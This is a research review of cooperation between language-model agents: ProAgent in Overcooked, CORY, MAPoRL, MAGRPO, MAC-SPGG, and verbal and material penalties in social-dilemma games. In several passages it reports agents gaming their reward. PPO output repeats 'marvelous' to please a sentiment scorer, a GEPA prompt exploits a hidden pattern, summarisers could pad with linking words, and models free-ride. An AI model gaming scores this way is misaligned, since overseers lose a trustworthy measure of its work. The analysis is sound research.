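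The poor result matters because Forced Coordination is the layout where a chef depends completely on the partner. In the other layouts, an agent that cooks well by itself can score highly with little coordination, and some of ProAgent's lead may come from cooking well by itself.

The researchers also tested ProAgent with five stand-ins for human partners, which were imitation models trained to copy the moves in recorded human games. ProAgent did best on four of the five layouts and averaged more than 10% above the previous best method. But an imitation model is a limited substitute for a person. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *NestRL* that people change their strategy in response to a teammate, unlike the fixed partners used in most training. Belief correction should help most with a partner who changes habits during the game.

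### What each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing the analysis and the prediction about the partner in one layout, Cramped Room.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| With analysis and belief about the partner | 204 |
| With analysis, without belief | 184 |
| With neither | 100 |

Writing an analysis before choosing a skill added about four soups per game, and predicting the partner's intention added one. The second gain is uncertain because the paper doesn't report the number of games or the range of these scores. The version without intention prediction also scored 197.3 and 194.2 on the same layout in the main comparison, so its results differed by 10 to 13 points between tests, over half of the supposed gain from predicting intention.

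Those main results come from the version without belief. Zhang and colleagues note in their description of the settings that the main experiments used prompts "with analysis but no intention". The model could still see what its partner was holding and mention it in the analysis, but it made no separate prediction for the system to correct, so ProAgent's lead over the trained methods is not evidence for belief correction. The researchers also interpret the good results with human stand-ins as a sign that ProAgent actively tries to understand its teammates, which is hard to accept if those games used the same prompts.

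Removing the Verificator lowered the success rate over 100 steps to 20%. The paper doesn't give the rate with the Verificator, and it doesn't define "success", a term that probably means Alice could carry out the chosen skill. The result suggests that the model often proposed impossible actions and needed a check to catch them. It doesn't show that the written explanation was necessary, since a program could instead remove impossible skills from the list before the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues did not test this simpler option.

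### Later results on the original layouts

Three years later, ProAgent still did well in most of the same kitchens. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the same five trained methods and again found it well ahead of them in Counter Circuit. As Player 1 in Forced Coordination, it again scored lower than PBT, 33.3 to 61.3, so its weakness in that position was probably not a chance result in the first experiment.

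Co-π-tree addresses the delay and cost of ProAgent's calls to a language model during play. The model instead writes a set of if-then rules in advance. One part predicts the partner's behaviour and the other chooses an action. After each practice game, the model reads a record of it, identifies a harmful rule and rewrites it. The system keeps the new rules only if they score at least as well as the old ones. During the final games, it follows the rules without calling the model.

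Co-π-tree scored higher than ProAgent in both positions on all five layouts, but always by less than one soup. Its main advantage is speed, with 97.1% less delay during play than the baselines. *CausalPlan* (2025) puts smaller open models into the ProAgent framework and adds a step that refines their planned actions. In the 2026 comparison, it scored within about 9 points of ProAgent in every case.

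### Knowing what the partner is doing and acting on it

Correct information about a partner helps only if the agent changes its plan in time. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues studied this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (August 2026). They re-implemented ProAgent in Burrito, a more complicated variant of Overcooked in which the chefs also chop and grill ingredients and wash plates. The partners were 12 trained agents with different preferences, in three groups: logistics (plating and washing), cooking, and sourcing ingredients.

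Their own system, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each skill the partner might be using. Suppose it gives washing plates a probability of 0.8 and chopping 0.2. The partner then makes a move that has a probability of 0.03 if they are washing and 0.6 if they are chopping. Multiplying gives 0.024 for washing and 0.12 for chopping, so the probability of chopping rises to 0.12 ÷ (0.024 + 0.12), or about 0.83. Because the move was so unlikely under the old estimate, the system also interrupts its own chef and prompts the language model for a new plan. It does this only if the old estimate was confident and stable, so that one odd step by an undecided partner doesn't change the plan.

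The re-implemented ProAgent replans only when its current skill ends, becomes impossible or takes too long. The table gives average scores on two of the three layouts and includes TALENTS, an agent trained in this game by reinforcement learning.

| Layout and partners | ProAgent (GPT-4o) | ProAgent (GPT-5.2) | BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 732 | 629 | 1,533 | 1,212 |
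| Open, cooking | 388 | 392 | 337 | 398 |
| Open, sourcing | 549 | 569 | 1,420 | 1,101 |
| Ring, logistics | 313 | 200 | 663 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 161 | 172 | 231 | 935 |
| Ring, sourcing | 271 | 337 | 506 | 1,237 |

ProAgent's lead over trained agents did not carry over to this game. TALENTS beat it in every row and on the third layout, a version of Forced Coordination where ProAgent averaged 0 to 9 points. A newer language model did not improve ProAgent's results overall. BayesBeliefAgent usually did much better than ProAgent, though not with cooking partners in the Open kitchen.

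The ProAgent in this study differs from the original in ways that probably hurt it. Its prompt forbids it to write out an analysis, a step that was worth 84 points in the original test. A fixed program supplies a line about the partner's likely intention, and this version has no belief correction. The low scores are therefore for a reduced version of ProAgent and do not show how well belief correction works.

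Goel and colleagues also report figures for ProAgent that probably describe BayesBeliefAgent with its interruptions turned off. In the Open kitchen, the agent labelled ProAgent recognised the partner's current skill 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the full BayesBeliefAgent. When its estimate was correct, it still chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of decisions, compared with 20%. The caption of a more detailed table attributes these figures to the version without interruptions. In all seven settings, the differences in the rate of unsuitable skills also match those reported elsewhere for that version. That version estimates the partner's skill in the same way as the full system, so the two should be equally accurate.

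If so, the figures are still useful as a test of interruption, because the two versions are otherwise identical. Another experiment tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, the agent scored 1,080 without any estimate, 1,190 when its prompt described the estimate in words, 1,405 when the estimate could only trigger an interruption, and 1,533 with both. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, and with sourcing partners in the Ring kitchen the version without an estimate scored highest. Still, the results suggest that a developer who adds a note about the partner to the prompt should also decide when the agent has to stop and read it.

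Replanning on a fixed timer may be enough if frequent calls to the model are acceptable. Replanning every ten steps scored 1,490 in the first of these settings, close to the full system's 1,533, but it required 43 interruptions per game instead of 2.

### When the partners can talk

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Collab-Overcooked*, a harder test, on the code of Overcooked-AI and ProAgent. They objected that many earlier benchmarks let one agent finish a supposedly joint task alone. In their version, each agent has different equipment, only one knows the recipe, and they have to exchange messages and pass ingredients across a counter. An agent that tries something impossible receives an error message and can choose again, much as in ProAgent. The agents also record their actions and their reflections on errors.

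The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty. Pairs of GPT-4o agents completed 94% of attempts at the easiest level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the hardest. Ten people playing in pairs were nearly perfect at every level. The language models in this study are now old, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The models usually made their first request for help correctly, but later requested actions too early or after their partner had already done them. When Sun and colleagues rearranged a recipe so that a later action came first, the models handled that action much better, which suggests that they had lost track of how far the task had progressed. This kind of feedback leaves out that information. An agent can learn from an error message that it can't cut an onion it isn't holding, but not that the soup now needs a dish.

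## Training on a shared numeric reward: CORY and later methods

ProAgent's weights don't change between games, so it keeps what it infers about a partner only while that information stays in the prompt. CORY does change the weights, using a score shared by two copies of one language model that help each other during training. It uses cooperation only for training, and either copy can work alone afterwards.

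### How CORY trains two copies

1. The developer duplicates the model. One copy starts as the pioneer and the other as the observer.
2. The pioneer answers a question.
3. The observer receives the same question along with the pioneer's answer, then writes its own.
4. A scoring function rates both answers, and each copy receives the sum of the two scores.
5. PPO updates each copy's weights separately, with a penalty for that copy's drift from the original model.
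6. Every five rounds of training, the copies swap roles.

In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a breakfast sells 60 stacks of pancakes at $4 each and 90 slices of bacon at $2 each. Suppose the pioneer correctly works out $240 and $180 but adds them up to $320. It scores 0. The observer reads this response, corrects the total to $420 and scores 1. Both copies receive the sum of the two scores, which is 1. If both had been right, each would have received 2.

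Language carries the pioneer's working to the observer, but the training signal is only the number. The pioneer earns a point here for a wrong answer, which is fair if its working helped. It would have earned the same point if the observer had ignored it, since CORY has no counterfactual test like COPPER's. The observer has no such reason to help, because the pioneer's score is already fixed when the observer starts to write. Adding that score can't change which answer is best for the observer, so the shared reward encourages only the pioneer to be useful to its partner. (The paper's pseudocode adds the pioneer's score twice. This is probably a misprint, and a developer should follow the formula, which adds both scores.)

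An observer that always has an answer to read may come to depend on it. Swapping roles trains each copy both with and without an answer to read, so Ma and colleagues can use either copy alone after training.

### The price of drifting

CORY measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The original model chooses each half the time, and the trained model chooses the first 90% of the time. The divergence is

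0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37

It would be 0 if the probabilities had not changed. The penalty is the sum of these values over the whole answer, multiplied by η, which was 0.01 for GSM8K. If the pioneer's total in the pancake example is 20 and the observer's is 10, their penalties are 0.2 and 0.1, leaving rewards of 0.8 and 0.9.

The film-review experiment shows why a developer might want this penalty. GPT-2 Large, trained with ordinary PPO, completed a review beginning "This is one of Jackies" with "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous marvelous magnificent" and continued in the same way. The sentiment model that supplied the reward scores such text highly. CORY's version continued with "Cruise movies are world famous worldwide has", which is also poor English but less repetitive.

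### What the experiments found

On film reviews, CORY and PPO reached similar task rewards after 100 rounds, but PPO's drift was more than twice CORY's. The combined score, task reward minus penalty, rose throughout training for CORY and fell for PPO. Because CORY trains two models, Ma and colleagues also used PPO to train GPT-2 XL, which has about twice as many parameters. That model quickly reached the maximum task reward, but its drift kept growing.

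The GSM8K experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. PPO's task reward peaked after about 50 rounds and then declined, while CORY's was steadier and higher. CORY's model solved 18% of the test problems on the first attempt. CORY also gave a better combination of task reward and drift than PPO at every η tested, from 0.00001 to 0.01.

CORY's learning rate in the main GSM8K comparison was ten times PPO's, but the researchers also tested both methods at each rate. At the higher rate, only PPO's output collapsed. At the lower rate, PPO trained stably and did almost as well as CORY in the sample answers, although PPO's drift was accelerating. With the larger Llama-2-13B at the lower rate, CORY remained stable but its task reward did not improve, while PPO's rose steadily.

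Low drift doesn't guarantee sensible answers either. In one of the paper's examples, the collapsed PPO model gives a muddled answer to a question about the cost of nuts and dried fruit, then generates a new question about holidays. CORY's low-drift model also fails to answer the question, and writes about somebody's notebooks instead.

The researchers also tested CORY with parts removed on the film-review task. When the observer could not see the pioneer's answer, task rewards became unstable and drift increased. When the copies kept their roles throughout, both earned good task rewards but drifted much further than in full CORY, and the pioneer drifted more than the observer.

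The observer may drift less because the penalty compares it with the original model given the same prompt, including the pioneer's answer. If the original model already tends to repeat an answer in its prompt, the observer can copy a good one with little penalty. This could also make CORY's drift look smaller than it should in the comparison with PPO, since each copy spends half its training as the observer and the paper doesn't state whether the drift curves include those rounds.

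### What CORY leaves untested

Ma and colleagues tested whether the shared reward mattered by changing how much the partner's score counted:

reward = own score + λ × partner's score

The CORY experiments set λ, the weight on the partner's reward, to −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Task rewards were much lower at the negative values, where a copy gains when its partner fails. This is as expected, since a pioneer with λ = −5 earns more by misleading the observer than by answering correctly. The experiments did not test λ = 0, which would let the observer read the pioneer's answer while each copy earned only its own score. They therefore show that competition lowers task reward, but not that sharing the reward raises it.

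The results are better evidence about training stability than about cooperation between separate agents. The two copies start out identical and have the same task and no private information. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether a trained copy works better with an unfamiliar partner. Even the evidence on stability comes from small, old models and three training runs per method.

### MAPoRL: training models to discuss an answer

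MAPoRL trains models for a discussion that continues when they are in use. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, use a simple game to argue that the agents should learn together. Collaborating earns an agent less at first than working alone, but leads to a high joint score if its partner collaborates too. If the partner does so with probability π, collaboration is worthwhile when

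π × (joint score − solo score) ≥ solo score − initial score for collaborating

With scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the partner has to collaborate at least half the time for collaborating to score as well as working alone. An agent trained with an uncooperative partner therefore learns to work alone, whereas two agents trained together can both change their behavior.

In the real system, a separately trained verifier model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the average score of all agents' later answers. Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.4, the two agents' revised answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and both rounds count equally. The revised answers average 0.8, so the reward for the first answer is (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

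Park and colleagues also tried bonuses and penalties for collaboration. An agent gains a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and loses the same amount for the reverse. It also gains a bonus if the majority moves from wrong to right after its answer, even if that answer was wrong. If the majority moves the other way, it loses reward. This second rule assigns credit crudely, because an agent that was right still loses reward when others mislead the group. The researchers describe the improvement from these incentives as relatively modest.

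The baseline was the same discussion between untrained models, mainly Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The table shows accuracy with three agents on a different kind of task from the one used in training. In ANLI, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
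| | | MAPoRL | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | | MAPoRL | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

First-round scores are identical because training covered only the later rounds. The trained models improved as the discussion went on, even on an unfamiliar task. When they answered GSM8K questions alone, they scored 60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9% for the untrained model. MAPoRL therefore improved their use of other agents' answers but not their mathematics, whereas CORY is meant to produce a better solo model. Some of the gain may come from the models getting used to long prompts full of other answers, since the untrained models did worst in the last round.

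Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate the best 1,280 of 12,800 recorded discussions, but its accuracy in the third round fell by 11.4 percentage points.

### MAGRPO: one score for the whole team

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give all agents one score for their joint result in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MAGRPO, has the team make several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's score with the average across attempts. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, and training makes every agent's response in the 0.8 attempt more likely. Unlike CORY, MAGRPO has no drift penalty, because the researchers wanted the models to move further from their starting point.

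In the programming experiment, one agent writes a helper function while another writes the main function without seeing the helper. The reward depends on the code's structure, its syntax and the share of tests it passes, with a bonus if the main function uses the helper. The table shows only the percentage of tests passed. The researchers created CoopHumanEval, a set of problems that can be divided between two agents.

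| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B models in sequence, untrained | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training clearly helped the pair, but on ordinary HumanEval problems the pair beat a single larger model only with error reports. In that version, programs check the first attempt and return written errors, so MAGRPO combines verbal feedback with a numeric reward. The reports confused the agents early in training and lowered their scores, but the agents gradually learned to use them. The comparison doesn't include untrained agents with the same reports, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt with more information.

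A writing experiment produced a larger but less convincing gain. Two agents wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post, and their score rose to 94.5%, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model. The score measures the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of linking words such as "however", but not their accuracy.

Comparing attempts becomes harder when agents take several turns. GRPO was designed to compare several answers to the same prompt, but *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that after the first exchange, each attempt's prompt contains a different conversation. A programmer agent whose partner has written a good helper has an easier task than one whose partner hasn't, so its higher score may have little to do with the quality of its own response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that unmodified GRPO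 is unstable with several agents and that normalising each agent's scores separately restores convergence. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups responses by agent and turn. On planning tasks, it reached 96.0–99.5% accuracy, compared with 14–47% for reinforcement learning with one agent, although its gains in programming and mathematics were much smaller.

### MAC-SPGG: paying agents to contribute

In a public-goods game, each player can pay to contribute to something that benefits everyone. A player who contributes nothing still gets a share, so free riding can pay. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, apply this idea to three language models that work on a task in sequence. Their method, MAC-SPGG, gives agent *i* the reward

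Rᵢ = −costᵢ + (ρ ÷ n) × C − P (if C < B) + γ × (cᵢ ÷ B) × C

where *cᵢ* is the score of the agent's own contribution, *C* is the score of the last agent's answer, *B* is the score needed for success and *n* is the number of agents. The cost can be the number of tokens used. ρ sets the shared return, *P* is a penalty for failure and γ sets a bonus for the agent's own contribution.

Suppose the first agent can raise its own score from 0.4 to 0.8 through extra effort that subtracts 0.2 from its reward, but the last agent will reach 0.9 either way. Without the bonus, the first agent loses 0.2 by making the effort. With γ = 1 and *B* = 0.8, its bonus rises from 0.45 to 0.9, which more than makes up for the loss. An earlier preprint, *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), multiplies an agent's score by its predecessor's score instead of the final score, so developers need to check which version they are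 using.

Liang and colleagues prove that with suitable values of ρ, γ and *P*, the game has a unique equilibrium in which every agent contributes. One condition is that ρ ÷ n exceeds the highest marginal cost of contributing. Under this condition, a player in an ordinary public-goods game gets back more than each contribution costs, so they have no reason to free ride. The method therefore avoids the social dilemma by changing the payoffs and does not show that agents would cooperate if the dilemma remained.

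PPO trains a small policy for each agent that chooses settings to guide its language model. The baselines included single models, majority voting and debate. In the main comparison, when each agent saw only the previous answer, the team scored 95% on GSM8K and 75% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Qwen3-8B alone, given a few worked examples, scored 92% on GSM8K, and majority voting scored 71% on MMLU. When agents saw all earlier answers, the team scored 93% on GSM8K and 69% on MMLU. Putting the same models in a different order raised the best scores to 96% and 78%.

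The effect of the incentives looks much larger when the trained team is compared with an untrained one. Three copies of Qwen3-8B solved 74–77% of GSM8K problems without MAC-SPGG and 94–95% with it. But one copy alone solved 92%, so training mostly recovered the accuracy lost by running the models in sequence. The paper also doesn't include a team trained on a plain shared score, which would show whether the public-goods reward itself made a difference. The order of the models mattered at least as much, since teams that ended with the smallest model scored only 61–72%.

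### When to train on a number

Numeric training makes sense when the developer can change the weights, score thousands of attempts reliably and use the trained agents often enough to recover the cost. It also suits skills that are hard to put into an instruction, such as judging when another agent's answer is better. Written feedback is more practical when the model is closed and commercial, when there are few attempts to learn from, or when the error can be explained in a sentence. GEPA's results against GRPO are consistent with this division.

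The team's organisation should also be settled before training. *History Matters* (2026) notes that methods such as MAGRPO train agents within a predefined arrangement of who takes part and how their outputs are combined. If that arrangement changes every week, editing a prompt takes less work than retraining.

The score also has to be more reliable than a single written comment, because training applies it thousands of times. For example, MAGRPO's summarisers could learn to add linking words to raise their score without becoming more accurate. Developers choose the reward in all four methods, so they can correct such a mistake. This is harder when agents write their own reward rules.

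None of the four main papers compares its method with agents that write reflections after failures. CORY compares its method mainly with PPO, and the other three mostly use untrained models under various prompts as baselines. The papers show that training can improve a team, but a developer who already has a working reflection loop would still need to test whether training is worth adding.

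## Penalising defection in words

MAC-SPGG avoids the social dilemma by changing the payoffs. Developers can't do this when their agent deals with other people's agents, but their agent can still object to what the others do. A linguistic penalty is written disapproval of an act, with or without a material loss. Suppose two agents share a computing budget and one takes 12 hours instead of the agreed 8. The other could respond in four ways.

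- **A bare reprimand** goes only to the agent at fault: "You took 12 hours. We agreed on 8."
- **A public reprimand** also reaches agents that may deal with the offender later, so it can damage a reputation.
- **A warning** announces a material loss: "If you do this again, you lose 4 hours next week."
- **A label** is text that a program later converts into a number. A model might mark the act "unfair", and the program would then subtract 2 points from the agent's reward.

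Disapproval doesn't make an act unethical. Companies' agents that have agreed to fix prices might reprimand the one that lowers its price.

### How large a penalty has to be

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points one of them earns.

| Its choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
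| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, with an expected fine of 2 | 3 | −1 |

Without a fine, defecting earns 2 extra points if the other agent cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so a self-interested agent defects either way. An expected fine of 2 points cancels the larger gain, leaving the agent indifferent when the other cooperates. Any higher expected fine makes cooperation better whatever the other does.

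The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the system catches half of all defections, the fine has to be at least 4. It has to be higher still if cooperators sometimes pay by mistake. When a defector pays with probability *p* and a cooperator with probability *q*, the condition is

(*p* − *q*) × fine ≥ 2

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, the fine has to be at least 10. If the two probabilities are equal, no fine is large enough.

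A fine can go to another agent instead of being lost. Hao and colleagues note that incentive designers commonly require transfers between agents to add up to zero. Here, a defector could give its 2-point fine to the other agent. The threshold stays the same, because the points an agent receives depend only on the other agent's choice.

A bare reprimand leaves every number in the table unchanged, so it can work in only two ways. Training may have given the model a disposition to comply with criticism or to put some weight on the other agent's payoff. Or the reprimand may affect later rounds. Suppose the agents play again with probability δ after each round, and a defection leads to mutual defection from then on. The defector gains 2 points now but earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so defecting doesn't pay if

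2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 2

This holds when δ is at least one half. The loss comes from the other agent's later behaviour, so an agent that expects no change in that behaviour can ignore the reprimand.

### Talk without fines

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which agents can talk but can't fine one another, so any penalty is verbal. Five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 double and refill the lake, but if each catches 15, the remaining 25 recover only to 50. The agents choose their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and discuss it.

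GPT-4o preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. Talking helped the four most successful models, whose overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the discussions. But the agents mostly agreed on limits in advance and rarely reprimanded one another. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of their remarks as negotiation, 45% as information, and the remaining 1% as excuses or punishment.

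The closest thing to a test of reprimands added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already played for three months. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch, discussed it with the others and then took less. On average, though, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and each agent's total harvest from 66 units to 35. All the groups with a newcomer could talk, so it is unclear how much worse the damage would have been without discussion.

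Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based it on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Average survival rose by four months. The sentence isn't a linguistic penalty, because it comes before the act and contains no blame. It also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the gain may come from better arithmetic rather than moral reasoning. In a separate test, models that had to choose a harvest alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

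A reprimand can include the same information. An agent can work out what to do next month from "You took 15 tons, and the fish stock shrinks if we each take more than 10," but not from "You were greedy."

### Reprimands that others can read

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. In its system, RepuNet, an agent writes a description of its partner after each encounter and adds a score from −1 to 1. It can also gossip about the partner and refuse to deal with it again. The penalty is both verbal and material, since an agent with a bad reputation loses future partners.

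| Version | Cooperation in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% |
| Without gossip | 90% |
| With gossip, without stored reputations | 46% |
| With neither | 9% |

Gossip made little difference, probably because the agents could learn enough from their own encounters. They also used it mainly for praise. In another experiment, on saving energy, around 90% of gossip was positive.

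*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) never pairs the same two agents twice, which makes gossip essential. In its donation game, a donor can give up *c* points so that the recipient gains a larger number, *b*. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, and both agents switch roles for their next encounters with others. The penalty is verbal because the message takes no points away, but later donors may read it and refuse to help.

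A donor with a good reputation gives up *c* now and receives *b* in the next round. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ × *b* ≥ *c*, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round later. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, γ has to be at least one third. The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to donate in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even in an endless game, universal defection remains an equilibrium, so gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

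The table shows how often agents donated in a game without a known end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

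The effect is large, although results for the last three models varied a lot between runs. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some chat models kept donating, which suggests a general disposition to cooperate.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the words mattered by replacing each message with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, but an undefined digit conveys little. Even when all the agents knew what the digits meant, several models cooperated less than with full messages, so the wording seems to add something beyond a verdict of good or bad.

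Whether a message is public can matter as much as its content. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages, but only to 70% with private ones. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). Private messages allowed side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. This comparison involved no fines, so any penalty was verbal, but not all the messages were reprimands.

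### Fines and other material losses

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested a material penalty. Twelve agents played a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the richest half moved on to the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, a donor could instead spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient.

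The option to punish raised the average final wealth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, made little difference to GPT-4o agents and substantially reduced the wealth of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and impoverished the whole group. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, or about 4 of 7,200 encounters if the figure covers all five runs. So few punishments can't have reduced defectors' wealth much. The threat of punishment may have been enough to improve the results, since the prompt warned all agents that others might punish them. But the improvement could also be due to chance, because Claude's results varied widely and cooperation had failed to develop in two of its five runs without punishment.

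*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) also used a purely material penalty. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each, joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how much to contribute to a shared project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. In the sanctioning group, a member could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or give another member 1. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round, so they couldn't reprimand each other or build lasting reputations.

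Deterring a free rider in this game would have taken few tokens. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4, because it keeps the 20 but loses its one-seventh share of the 32 they would have produced. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishment, the free rider loses 18.

The table compares several models with people in an earlier experiment of the same design. Free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

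| Participants | Average contribution | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less. Their results provide less evidence about punishment. Llama agents cooperated with almost no punishment, while o3-mini agents always joined the sanctioning group, punished more often relative to rewards and still contributed little more than half their tokens. The o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, so they usually could not be fined.

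Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion about reasoning. They argue that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and will cooperate when a good reputation benefits them. Both sets of results could be right, because an agent whose name changes every round can't build a reputation.

Fines can also reduce cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the chance to impose material penalties raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language models by 0.25 to 2.32. The models punished agents more for contributing more. In the earlier formula, *q* was higher than *p*, so larger fines would have made matters worse.

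Fines that are too small also fail. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over a simulated population by the second iteration when the researchers left the size of the material penalty to the model. When they stated higher penalties, the whole population adopted cooperative strategies.

### Effort that nobody sees

Moral hazard arises when an agent must sacrifice something to make an effort that is hard to observe and mainly benefits someone else. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tests whether language models make such an effort. The game has no verbal or material penalty for declining, so it measures the existing dispositions that a reprimand would have to act on.

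Each of two agents has to choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a query cost *k* and giving up a chance to earn 0.35 points for itself. It can then post an anonymous warning. In a controlled version with a scripted partner, Malenfant varied α, the agent's share of the reward for the team's success. With two agents, this share was worth α points, so helping paid off for the agent only if

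α ≥ 0.35 + *k*

At a query cost of 0.10, the agent needed a share of at least 0.45 to avoid ending up worse off by helping. Below that, helping still benefited the team.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. All three understood the payoffs perfectly, so arithmetic does not explain the differences. A bare reprimand would probably affect Sol least, though Malenfant did not test this.

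A disposition in one setting may not carry over to another. When Fable played the full game without a scripted partner, it paid for information in only 5.6% of episodes at a cost of 0.15.

A team can also succeed without its agents helping each other. Malenfant used GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, to improve the team's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always had the highest visible value, and the new prompt exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Before those tests, a critic that looked only at the team's score would have had no reason to object.

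### Designing a reprimand

The agent that suffers from a defection usually knows most about it, but may exaggerate. A separate monitor has less reason to exaggerate, but needs access to the record. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, each agent prefers to leave it to the others. A written reprimand takes almost no effort, which reduces this problem but makes false accusations just as easy.

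Agents may also fail to criticise defection. Chat models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly responded to it with neutral comments, whereas reasoning models usually criticised it. All the models that Piedrahita and colleagues tested gave more rewards than punishments. Developers who want agents to reprimand each other should probably tell them to, or give one agent the job.

The evidence should include what happened before the act, because an agent that refuses to help may be defecting or responding to an earlier defection. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed each donor a chain of up to three past donations, starting with what the recipient last gave and to whom, then what that partner had given in the round before, and so on. When they shortened the chain to one donation, cooperation increased less with Claude and no longer emerged with Gemini.

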